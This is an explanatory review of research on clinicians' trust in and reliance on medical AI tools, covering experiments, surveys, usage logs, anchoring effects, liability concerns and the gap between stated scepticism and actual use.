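A general warning gives a clinician no way to know which recommendations to doubt. Suppose a doctor initially disagrees with an AI on 20 patients, and the AI is right about 15 of them and the doctor about the other five. Without a warning, the doctor switches to the AI's answer 60% of the time, correcting nine mistakes and introducing three. If a warning lowers the switch rate to 40% regardless of whether the AI is right, the doctor corrects six mistakes and introduces two. The doctor then makes one fewer new mistake but leaves three more of the original ones uncorrected. A cue about the individual case could do better if it makes the doctor doubt wrong answers much more often than right ones.

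Clinicians seem to respond to information about a particular answer, such as a supporting citation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. But when they were right and the model was wrong, a supporting citation cut the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%.

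These differences are far larger than any the videos or tutorials produced. They may exaggerate the effect of the citations, because the support seems to have varied naturally between answers, and answers with good citations may also have been more convincing in other ways. Still, the physicians had reason to be persuaded by evidence that supported an answer, and this made them more likely to be misled when the answer was wrong.

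Uncertainty scores are meant to show when the AI may be mistaken. In the user study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts who saw such scores still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which would have encouraged agreement. When the experts then saw an explanation of the uncertainty, their confidence tended to fall if the prediction was wrong and its score was high, as intended. If the prediction was wrong but its score was low, the effect was mixed, and in four responses experts reported more confidence because the explanation matched their own doubts. These were changes in stated confidence, so they do not show whether the explanations would have changed a diagnosis.

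The Lahore team designed a second trial that combines a general cue with one about the case. The registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gives a start date of January 2026 and a planned enrolment of 50 physicians, each with at least ten hours of training in using language models. They diagnose six cases with recommendations from a chatbot, half of them containing deliberate errors. The control group sees only the recommendations. The other group also sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a coloured signal for each recommendation. The colour depends on the average confidence of an ensemble, which combines several AI outputs for the same case:

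- Red means that confidence is below the chatbot's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is at or above that level but below 100%.
- Green means that the outputs agree completely, though a standard caution still appears.

The registration gives no results, but the design limits what they could show. Physicians in the treatment group see both the accuracy figure and the colours, so a difference between the groups could come from either or both. A third group that saw only the accuracy figure would have helped separate their effects. Because the AI is wrong in half the cases, becoming suspicious of all its advice would also harm physicians' decisions less than it would with a more accurate tool. To show that the signals improve judgement rather than just reduce reliance, the researchers would need to compare the groups separately on right and wrong recommendations. Even then, a physician who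 rejects a recommendation marked red may be relying on the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty, and so may not trust the AI any less.

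## Surveys, interviews and records from AI tools in clinical use

In most experiments, doctors respond to an unfamiliar AI in a short session with no real patient at risk. Surveys and interviews can reach doctors who have used a tool for months, and hospital software can log what they did with it. Very few researchers have collected both self-reports and logs from the same clinicians.

### Wide use alongside worry

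The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. O'Reilly (2026) reported the headline figure, that 81% use AI professionally, in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* for the AMA's news service. The breakdown in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a lower figure. Of those who answered this question, 72% used at least one of 17 listed applications, and another 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered.

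About 40% of the physicians were equally excited and concerned about AI, and 88% were at least mildly concerned that it would erode doctors' skills. More were somewhat or very concerned about students and residents losing skills (70%) than about losing their own (28%).

Most of this use is not advice about a patient, so wide use alongside worry does not by itself show a perception-behaviour gap. The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. A doctor who uses software to write up a visit has no recommendation to follow or reject, and can worry about AI's effect on trainees without being inconsistent. The survey also did not cover whether the physicians who used diagnostic tools followed them. It did not find general distrust,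 since 76% said that AI gave them some advantage in caring for patients.

More physicians may soon receive clinical advice from AI. Among physicians who considered AI diagnostic assistance relevant to their work, 45% were already using it or expected to by the end of 2026.

### How far doctors think AI changes their decisions

*Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of doctors at a South Korean hospital where software had been marking possible abnormalities on adult chest X-rays for over a year. Of the hospital's 194 doctors, 123 responded and 91 answered every question. Using a slider from 0 to 100, doctors rated how much they had changed their own readings after consulting the AI. The average rating was 16 among radiologists and 21 among clinicians in other specialties.

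The paper's abstract presents these averages as shares of clinicians, reporting that about 21% changed their readings. But the detailed results show that most clinicians reported at least a little influence, since at least three-quarters answered 1 or higher and half answered 17 or higher. An answer of 21 could mean either that a clinician changed a fifth of their readings or that the AI had a modest effect on their readings in general.

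These doctors rated their trust in the tool at about 65 out of 100, so they did not report distrusting it. But only 20% said they consulted it because its results were accurate. Three-quarters said they used it to reduce the risk of missing something, and 28% said checking it had become routine. The survey covers an early period of use, and the hospital had already upgraded the software once, so the survey's figures are mainly of historical interest.

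Interviews can show what doctors mean when they say that they, not the AI, make the decision. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainees in German general practice between March and June 2026. All of them used AI, mostly ChatGPT and the AI features of a medical reference service. Fourteen said the decision remained with the physician. Fourteen also used AI for ideas, such as diagnoses they had not considered, and nine used it to check a judgement they had already made.

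These answers are compatible. If a trainee adds a disease to the list of possibilities because ChatGPT suggested it, orders a blood test and then decides on treatment, the trainee has made the decision and the AI has influenced it. One participant made this distinction: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

Three trainees said that AI had strongly influenced them or nearly had. Seven thought that general practitioners were especially open to influence because they cover a broad field and often have no colleague nearby. Dreher and colleagues warn that the trainees may have given socially acceptable answers. The interviews also did not record actual decisions, so the first three may simply have been more candid or more observant than the rest.

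### Anticipated decisions about an imaginary tool

Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, asked 420 US physicians in family and internal medicine what they would do with an imaginary tool called MedAssist. The physicians answered between May 2023 and January 2024, when fewer doctors had used AI than now. Each read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression, which might need medication, or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which might need a referral. The researchers presented the case in stages and randomly varied the details at each stage, a design called a sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial (SMART).

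Physicians who had used AI or knew a good deal about it agreed more strongly that MedAssist's result had contributed to their decision, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They also agreed more strongly that it had improved the patient's care. But they did not report more trust in the tool or more willingness to use it, so a question about trust may miss some of the influence that physicians report. Physicians with the medication case said they relied slightly more on their own examination than those with the referral case, by 0.15 points, though this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

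All of these results are about what physicians said, including what they said they would decide. MedAssist recommended treatment to some randomly chosen physicians and advised others against it, so comparing the two groups would have shown how far the advice changed their stated decisions. The article reports how these decisions varied with the type of case, the amount of information about the tool and the physicians' experience, but not how they varied with the recommendation.

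### A brain-haemorrhage detector in opinions and reading times

The radiologists in a 2026 survey were much more critical of their AI than the Korean doctors. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports the answers of 65 radiologists. They worked in teleradiology, reading scans sent from other sites, and their software marked suspected bleeding on head CT scans. Only 29.2% would recommend keeping the tool, and one wrote, "Please remove AI completely." Only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Four (6.2%) said they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly when the AI had found nothing.

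Other answers suggest that the AI still affected some of these sceptics, even though the answers above, taken at face value, show them unswayed. About 31% said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that the 6.2% figure is self-reported, concerns a professionally sensitive matter, and does not measure how carefully anyone looked.

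Reading times from the same network offer a partial check. In *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) compared scans from before the AI was introduced with scans from January 2023 to February 2024, when it was in use.

| Radiologist's report | AI | Scans | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleeding | Not yet in use | 49,007 | 8 min 25 s |
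| No bleeding | No alert | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s |
| No bleeding | False alert | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s |
| Bleeding | Correct alert | 1,192 | 13 min 34 s |
| Bleeding | No alert | 384 | 14 min 23 s |

When the AI raised no alert, radiologists took an average of 13 seconds longer to read a scan than they had taken over scans without bleeding before the AI arrived. This fits with the small number who admitted to less scrutiny, but an average could not have revealed a few careless readers. If 6% of radiologists had each saved a full minute per scan, the average would have fallen by less than four seconds. Reading time is also only a rough guide to how closely someone looks.

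Radiologists spent about a minute longer reading scans with false alerts than scans with no alert. They may have distrusted the alerts and still spent time checking them, which would be sensible. But many respondents blamed false alerts on calcium deposits and image artefacts, and scans with these features may take longer to read anyway. Telling the two explanations apart would require reading times for older scans that the AI would have flagged.

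Radiologists reported 384 bleeds without an alert, so they did not always accept the AI's negative results. But the records cannot show how often those results wrongly reassured them, because the study treated the radiologists' own reports as correct. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a bleed, the scan counted as a correct negative.

The survey was anonymous, so nobody can match the opinions to the reading times. The two studies cover the same network and software, but not necessarily the same radiologists.

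Another evaluation of a brain-haemorrhage tool compared radiologists' reports with and without AI across 9,954 scans. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, the radiologists' specificity was 99.8% without the AI and 99.3% with it. For every 1,000 patients who had no bleeding, radiologists wrongly reported it in about two when they worked alone and about seven when they had the AI. Some radiologists may have accepted false alerts, but the scans came from two separate phases, which may have differed in other ways. The evaluation did not measure the radiologists' opinions of the AI, so it is not evidence of a gap between what they say and what they do.

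### Praise and unresolved alerts in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed records come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the clinician's notes at several points during a visit and return a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means a possible safety problem, and the clinician must view and acknowledge the signal before continuing. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had access to the tool with those who did not. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model.

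The software also ran for clinicians who could not see its signals, so the researchers could count how many visits ended in red without the advice. An ordinary log of accepted and rejected advice lacks this baseline. At first the signals made little difference, and 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups. Penda then made the tool more reliable and began actively encouraging its use. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the signals and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

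At the end of the study, all 36 clinicians who had access to AI Consult and answered a survey said it had improved the quality of their care, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. By then, clinicians as a group both praised the tool and acted on its advice, so there was no sign that they distrusted it while relying on it.

Early in the study, clinicians may have approved of advice they did not follow, the reverse of distrusting advice but following it. In the first two weeks, about 87% of their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were positive, yet they left about as many problems unresolved as colleagues who saw no signals. This evidence is weak because red signals did not always appear reliably at first, clinicians rated only one response in eight over the whole study, and some ratings were of green signals that required no action.

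The later fall in red signals may not reflect greater trust. Penda's campaign included measurement and incentives, and a clinician may resolve an alert because a manager is counting them. Leaving an alert unresolved was also not always a mistake. Independent physicians reviewed visits that had ended with a red signal about treatment and found a treatment error in 68% of them, so they considered the clinician's choice acceptable in nearly a third.

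Counting responses to alerts can also miss advice that clinicians have learned to anticipate, because they may no longer trigger an alert to accept or override. The share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it. Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians had learned to avoid the problems the tool usually flagged.

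Penda had most of the data needed to test for a gap directly. The researchers could calculate how often each clinician ended a visit with a red alert, and found that those with the highest rates had slipped back by the end of the campaign. They suspected that these clinicians were disengaged. But the opinion survey was anonymous, so its answers could not be matched to these rates. About 21 of the 57 clinicians with access did not answer it, possibly including those who ignored the most alerts.

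Studies of AI tools in real care usually have either opinion surveys or logs, but not both. Penda and the teleradiology network had both but could not link them for individual clinicians. As a result, there is almost no direct evidence on whether clinicians who distrust an AI tool follow it when they treat patients.

### Advice that clinicians accept in part

Even linked logs could be misleading if they recorded only whether a clinician accepted a recommendation. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which physicians overrode more than 90% of alerts from decision support software. The review covered drug interaction warnings, which need not come from AI, and many of the overrides seemed to result from competing demands on the physicians' attention. An override may therefore be weak evidence of what the physician thought of the advice.

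Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, show how much a record of only whether clinicians accepted AI advice can leave out. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four sepsis patients in an on-screen simulation. The patients came from past hospital records, and the recommendations came from a real AI model. Clinicians decided whether to increase, decrease or maintain each patient's fluids and vasopressor. They treated the first patient without AI advice and the other three with it.

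Seven clinicians never let the AI change a decision. Three either accepted each recommendation in full or dismissed it, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The largest group, of 12, took some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One clinician did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids did not work. A log would record that decision as a rejection, although the clinician partly agreed with the advice and might have carried it out later.

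Clinicians matched the AI on both treatments in about 42% of decisions with advice and 33% without it. Only 24 decisions were made without advice, so that difference could easily be chance. Clinicians did what most senior doctors would have done in 50% of decisions with advice and 63% without it. This difference was not significant either, but it suggests that the advice may have moved some clinicians away from the usual treatment without bringing them into full agreement with the AI. Of the 36 decisions with advice that departed from the senior doctors' usual choice, only six matched the AI completely.

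Clinicians rated the AI 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it explained which patient characteristics had shaped its recommendation, but they did not agree with it more often. Across individuals, however, opinions and behaviour were related. The 12 negotiators, who used the AI selectively, rated its advice 4.6 for usefulness on average, compared with 2.8 among the other clinicians. One would expect the opposite if distrustful clinicians were the ones following the advice.

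The recordings also include a clinician who followed the AI's advice without conviction. This clinician would have tried fluids if working alone, but was comfortable accepting the AI's vasopressor because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". A questionnaire might have recorded little trust in the AI even though a log would have recorded acceptance. Some of the clinicians who kept to their own decisions said that the AI had made them doubt those decisions, an influence that a log of treatments would not show.

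### How accurately clinicians judge a tool's effect on them

Researchers can check clinicians' reports about their own work against independent measurements of the same thing. *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* describes a survey of 22 doctors who perform colonoscopies. Their group had tested an AI that marks possible growths in the bowel, and the trial, run in ordinary practice, had found no benefit. Before they learned this result, 38% of the doctors believed that the AI had improved their detection of abnormalities, and 72% wanted it for all colonoscopies. Those who believed it had helped them were not necessarily wrong, because an average effect near zero can conceal improvement in some doctors, but the trial found no benefit for the group overall.

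The teleradiologists judged their tool's effect on reading time fairly well. Only 11% said that it shortened their reading time. In the earlier records, the average reading time across all scans without bleeding was about 18 seconds longer after the AI's introduction.

The survey's respondents seem to have been less accurate about how many bleeds the AI caught. It flagged 76% of the bleeds that radiologists reported, but only 32% of respondents agreed that it correctly identified most cases. Some of the others may have been neutral, and the tool may have performed differently by the time of the survey. False alerts also outnumbered correct ones by nearly four to one, so radiologists could have formed a low opinion of the tool from its alerts while still often using the correct ones.

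These checks cover speed and detection, which researchers can measure across many patients. Neither the colonoscopy survey nor the teleradiology records show whether clinicians can tell when the AI has affected a particular diagnosis.

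## Why words and decisions diverge

Clinicians who follow AI advice they say they distrust may be making a mistake, or they may have a sensible reason that the questionnaire didn't ask about. Whether anything needs fixing depends on which it is. Noisy measurement can also create an apparent gap, so psychology and incentives need to explain only the gap that remains after accounting for that noise.

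### When the clinician's own judgement is worse

A doctor can think poorly of an AI and still do better by following it. Suppose a doctor has to say whether each of 100 patients has a fracture, and would be right about 60 of them alone. The doctor believes that an AI would be right about 70. An adviser that errs on three patients in ten might well get 2 out of 5 for trust. If the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently, their answers divide like this:

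| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 42 | 18 |
| Doctor wrong | 28 | 12 |

Suppose a doctor's first answer is right for 60 of 100 patients, an AI's answer is right for 70, and their mistakes are independent. The two will disagree about 46 patients, and a doctor who always switches to the AI's answer will get ten more diagnoses right than one who never does. If the mistakes overlapped more, the two would disagree less often, but the AI would still be right in ten more of the disagreements than the doctor.

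The conclusion depends more heavily on three other assumptions:

- The doctor's belief about the AI is correct for patients like these.
- The two kinds of mistake do similar harm. Following the AI stops being worthwhile if the 18 mistakes it introduces are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the 28 it prevents.
- The doctor cannot tell which patients they judge well. Suppose the doctor is 90% accurate on 25 easy patients and no better than a coin toss on the other 75, which still makes 60% overall. If the AI is 70% accurate on both kinds, the doctor does best by keeping the first answer for the easy patients and following the AI for the rest, which gets 75 right.

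On this explanation, clinicians follow advice they doubt mainly when they doubt their own judgment more. The intensive care clinician who accepted a drug recommendation because the choice was "a coin toss anyway" fits this explanation well. To test it, researchers need to know how confident clinicians were without the AI, as well as how much they trusted its advice.

Following an AI's advice can help clinicians. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who disagreed with an AI about an image of the ear adopted its diagnosis in 395 of 499 cases. They were right in 96% of those cases, and in 32% of the cases where they rejected its diagnosis. Professors adopted it in 66% of disagreements and senior residents in 84%, which is consistent with less expert clinicians having more to gain from the AI.

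The dermatologists who rarely changed an answer do not fit this explanation, because they would have scored far better by copying the AI. Either they overestimated their own ability or they cared about something besides the number of correct answers.

### Doubts about AI in general

Lee and See drew on the work of Ajzen and Fishbein, who argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts an action well only when both concern the same action, target, context and time. "I don't trust AI in medicine" differs from "I will give this patient the recommended dose now" in all four. Ajzen and Fishbein also expected a general attitude to predict the total of many related actions better than it predicts any single action.

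The argument fits the results of two experiments, in which dermatologists' behaviour was more closely linked to their trust in a particular system than intensive care doctors' behaviour was to their enthusiasm for AI in general. But the experiments also differed in many other ways.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran a closer test in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In their first experiment, 105 doctors decided which of 60 imaginary patients to treat after seeing how an AI had classified each one. Afterwards the doctors rated how reliable the AI's classification was and responded to 20 statements about AI in general. Neither measure significantly predicted how much their treatment decisions followed the AI.

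If the main problem were that survey questions are too general, the question about this particular AI should have predicted behaviour better than the general statements did. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.02 for the specific question and about 0.18 for positive attitudes to AI in general (the paper does not report the direction). Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the experiment neither supports nor refutes Ajzen and Fishbein's argument.

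People also act against specific opinions. Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 105 trainee doctors about gifts from drug companies. Thirteen considered free conference lunches inappropriate and 18 said the same of free pens, but all of them had accepted the gift they considered inappropriate.

Where specificity does explain a gap, nobody has made a mistake.

### What colleagues would think

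Clinicians may also express more scepticism than they feel because their profession respects it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate an imaginary physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the physician's clinical skill 5.93 on average when the description did not mention AI. The average was 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to verify a decision and 3.79 when AI was the main decision-making tool.

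The same clinicians rated generative AI slightly above the midpoint for improving the accuracy of assessments, and a version customised for their institution higher still, but they thought less of a colleague who used it. The public also seems to think less of doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated these doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, though by less than 0.3 points on each measure.

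Doctors therefore have a reason to say they use AI to check their decisions, even if it also shapes them. The German trainees who said they used it to check their own judgement may have described their practice accurately, or they may have chosen the more respectable description. Yang and colleagues did not test whether concern about reputation changes what clinicians say in surveys. Their respondents may also have judged fairly, since a doctor who needs AI to make the main decision may really be less skilled.

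If clinicians understate their trust in AI to protect their reputations, they should report more trust when colleagues cannot see their answers, while their decisions stay the same. The teleradiologists' scathing answers are hard to explain this way, because their survey was anonymous. Where reputation does explain the gap, the decision may be sound and only the stated scepticism is misleading.

### The risk of overriding the AI

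A doctor who doubts an AI's advice may still follow it because a mistake looks worse in court when the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public acting as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

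How radiologists use the AI also affects whether mock jurors blame them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by the same group, in which the AI again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

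Doctors judge each other in a similar way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient whom a chemotherapy dose had harmed. Their 248 German physicians rated the treating doctor's decision 6.03 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor had accepted an AI's advice to give the standard dose, and 5.31 if the doctor had rejected it. US and German adults showed the same pattern, as US adults had in an earlier version of the experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

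When the AI recommended the standard dose, rejecting it meant departing from both usual practice and the AI's advice, so that comparison alone does not isolate the AI's effect. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting it similarly, even though rejecting it meant keeping to usual practice. They therefore seem to have given some weight to the AI's advice itself.

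Fear of liability should push clinicians more strongly to act on an AI's alert than to accept its all-clear. Jurors judged the radiologist who had dismissed a correct alert most harshly, though half still blamed the one who had agreed with a wrong all-clear. About a third of the teleradiologists reported feeling legally vulnerable if they overrode their AI. But fear of liability can also discourage clinicians from following AI. One psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected that a colleague who trusted the machine would still take the blame if the patient died.

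None of these studies measured whether fear of a lawsuit changed a doctor's decision. That fear is also a poor explanation for why doctors rely on AI in simulations, where no patient can sue, unless they bring habits from the clinic. In real care, following an alert out of fear of a lawsuit can be prudent for the doctor but bad for the patient, who may go through unnecessary tests.

### The work of checking

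A busy clinician may doubt a recommendation but accept it anyway because checking it would take more time than the likely error seems to justify. If clinicians do this to save effort, they are likely to accept more doubted advice when they are busy or when rejecting it takes extra steps, and to ignore the AI when keeping their own answer is easier.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second possibility. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise. They often spent little time on the AI's answers, and changed only about 5% of their own answers that differed from the AI's. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, even though the second group had an extra step.

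The second group may have revised so little because they wanted to save effort or because they were confident in their first answers. Some participants found the AI's errors tiresome. One said of wrongly flagged findings that "it's an extra step to 'ignore' it", and another described searching for something that turned out not to be there. The teleradiologists took longer to read scans with false alerts, perhaps because they were checking advice they doubted.

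Researchers could test the effort explanation by varying how many steps it takes to reject a recommendation, which this experiment did not do. Even if the explanation is right, accepting doubted advice to save time is not always an error, because checking a trivial finding takes time away from other patients.

### Advice that comes first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they encounter, which psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark before examining the image may look for signs that support it and adjust too little. This is an error because the same evidence leads to a different decision depending on the order it arrives in.

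The dog X-ray study provides some evidence of this. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be much alike, so a sudden jump in reporting there reflects the effect of the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 11 for those who answered first.

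On the findings with the clearest right answers, the radiologists who saw the flags from the start did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Most of the effect came from minor findings. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of the flagged findings that were critical to the animal's health.

Experiments with physicians suggest the same thing, though less clearly. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher reports that physicians were particularly deferential when a language model's explanation came first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a chatbot either before or after diagnosing written cases. Those who consulted it first scored 85% on average and those who consulted it afterward scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. But the first group scored about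 nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The chatbot outscored unaided physicians, so greater deference to it could explain that result.

Clinicians can also anchor on their own first answer. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* found that clinicians tended to stay with their initial list of diagnoses after seeing an AI's. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, 14 of the physicians who answered first had no further conversation with the chatbot, and all 14 still revised something. The chatbot wrote a comparison of its analysis with theirs, which may have made the differences harder to overlook. Transcripts also suggested that its supposedly independent analysis had drifted towards the physician's answers.

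Eye-tracking evidence is mixed on whether AI marks narrow the search for other findings. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared how radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI. According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area with the AI and 11.1% without it, and spent a second longer on the lesion when they had the AI. They were also more accurate with it, so the narrower search did not reduce their overall accuracy.

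Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite in three radiologists reading chest X-rays. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists found it sooner but then looked at about ten percentage points more of the lungs and took five seconds longer than without boxes. All three read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so familiarity may account for some of the difference.

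Anchoring explains why clinicians follow AI advice better than it explains why they say they distrust it, because it should also make them think better of the advice. The veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start called them useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% in the other group, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Clinicians' words and anchored decisions are more likely to diverge when the words express an opinion they already held, such as a general dislike of AI.

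### Influence that goes unnoticed

Clinicians who believe they ignored the AI will sincerely say so, even if it changed their decisions. Their reports should then understate the AI's measured effect.

Surveys about drug promotion suggest that doctors underestimate its influence on themselves. Among trainees surveyed by Steinman and colleagues, 61% said promotion had no effect on what they prescribed, but only 16% thought the same was true of other doctors. An interview in I.M. Matters (2010), a magazine for internal medicine specialists, discusses a later survey in which 36% thought gifts or food affected their own prescribing and 52% thought they affected colleagues'. The interviewee says people are poor at recognising what influences them. The doctors could instead have overestimated the effect on others, and neither comparison used prescribing records.

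The experiments by Vinas and colleagues show how an AI can shape what doctors conclude from their own observations. For each of 60 patients with an invented disease, the doctor saw whether an AI had rated the patient's sensitivity to a drug as high or low, decided whether to give the drug, and learned whether the patient recovered. The AI's classification was meaningless. Afterward, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each category from 0 to 100.

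| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

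In the first experiment, the doctors may have mistaken the result of their own choices for a difference between patients. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 65% against 48% of the others. That cannot explain the second experiment, in which both categories recovered equally often whatever the doctors did. The doctors still rated a useless drug as fairly effective, and 20 points more effective for the patients whom the AI had called highly sensitive.

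A doctor in this position could honestly say they were convinced by the patients' recoveries, not by the AI. But Vinas and colleagues did not ask the doctors whether the AI had influenced them, so the experiments do not show that the doctors were unaware of its influence. The experiments also do not show a perception-behaviour gap. Doctors in the first experiment rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, so on average they did not distrust it.

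The researchers accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and had no warning that the system was untested. The doctors' choices also gave them little evidence that the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, they left an average of only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug.

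Of the possible explanations for this gap, unnoticed influence would be the most troubling for a hospital that relies on its clinicians' scepticism, because clinicians cannot correct for an influence they do not know about.

### Telling anchoring from reasonable reliance

Clinicians follow an AI's advice both because they anchor on it and because they sensibly take its accuracy into account. Only anchoring makes their decision depend on whether they see the advice before or after the X-ray. A doctor who weighs the advice by its reliability should reach the same decision either way.

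Comparing the two procedures in the veterinary experiment cannot settle the matter, because one group also had to commit to an answer first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, explains that answering first may give people a standard to compare the advice against, or may make them reluctant to change their minds. The experiment did not measure either process.

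A better test would use radiologists who are about 70% accurate on a yes-or-no question when working alone. Half would see the AI's answer before the X-ray. The other half would study the X-ray for 30 seconds before seeing the AI's answer, without recording their own. Everyone would have the same total time with the image. Within each half, the researchers would tell some radiologists that the AI was right 55% of the time and others that it was right 85% of the time. They could make both statements true by varying the AI's errors on some X-rays, then compare the groups only on the remaining X-rays, where the advice was identical. A fifth group would read those remaining X-rays without AI, to show how often radiologists make the same mistakes unaided. The radiologists who received AI advice would rate each recommendation after making their decision.

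If reliance is reasonable, the radiologists should largely disregard the 55% AI and often follow the 85% one, whether they see the advice first or second. If they are anchoring, those who see the 55% AI's answer first should repeat its mistakes more often than those who see it second. Detecting a difference of six percentage points, as in the veterinary experiment, would take about 40 radiologists per group if they varied as much as the veterinary radiologists did. If radiologists rated the 55% AI's wrong answers poorly but repeated them more often when shown them first, their perception-behaviour gap would also be an error.

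## What a survey can and cannot show about a clinical AI tool

Few hospitals could run a five-group experiment on every AI tool they consider, but most could send their staff a questionnaire. Researchers also rely mainly on questionnaires to measure trust. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, 57 of which explicitly measured trust. In 41 of the 57, participants rated their trust or something close to it, such as their willingness to use the tool. Nineteen used interviews or other qualitative methods, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI, and only six checked whether trust matched the AI's competence. Some studies used more than one method.

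Strong and colleagues conclude that the 57 studies cannot show how far stated trust and reliance diverge, or in which direction. Gains in stated trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the tool were reported in 28 studies, and favourable changes in behaviour in 11, but most of that difference could come from what researchers chose to measure. Only 17 studies observed behaviour, while 41 collected ratings. If the 28 all came from the studies with ratings, and the 11 from those that observed behaviour, the shares are 68% and 65%. These percentages are rough because the review does not break the results down this way.

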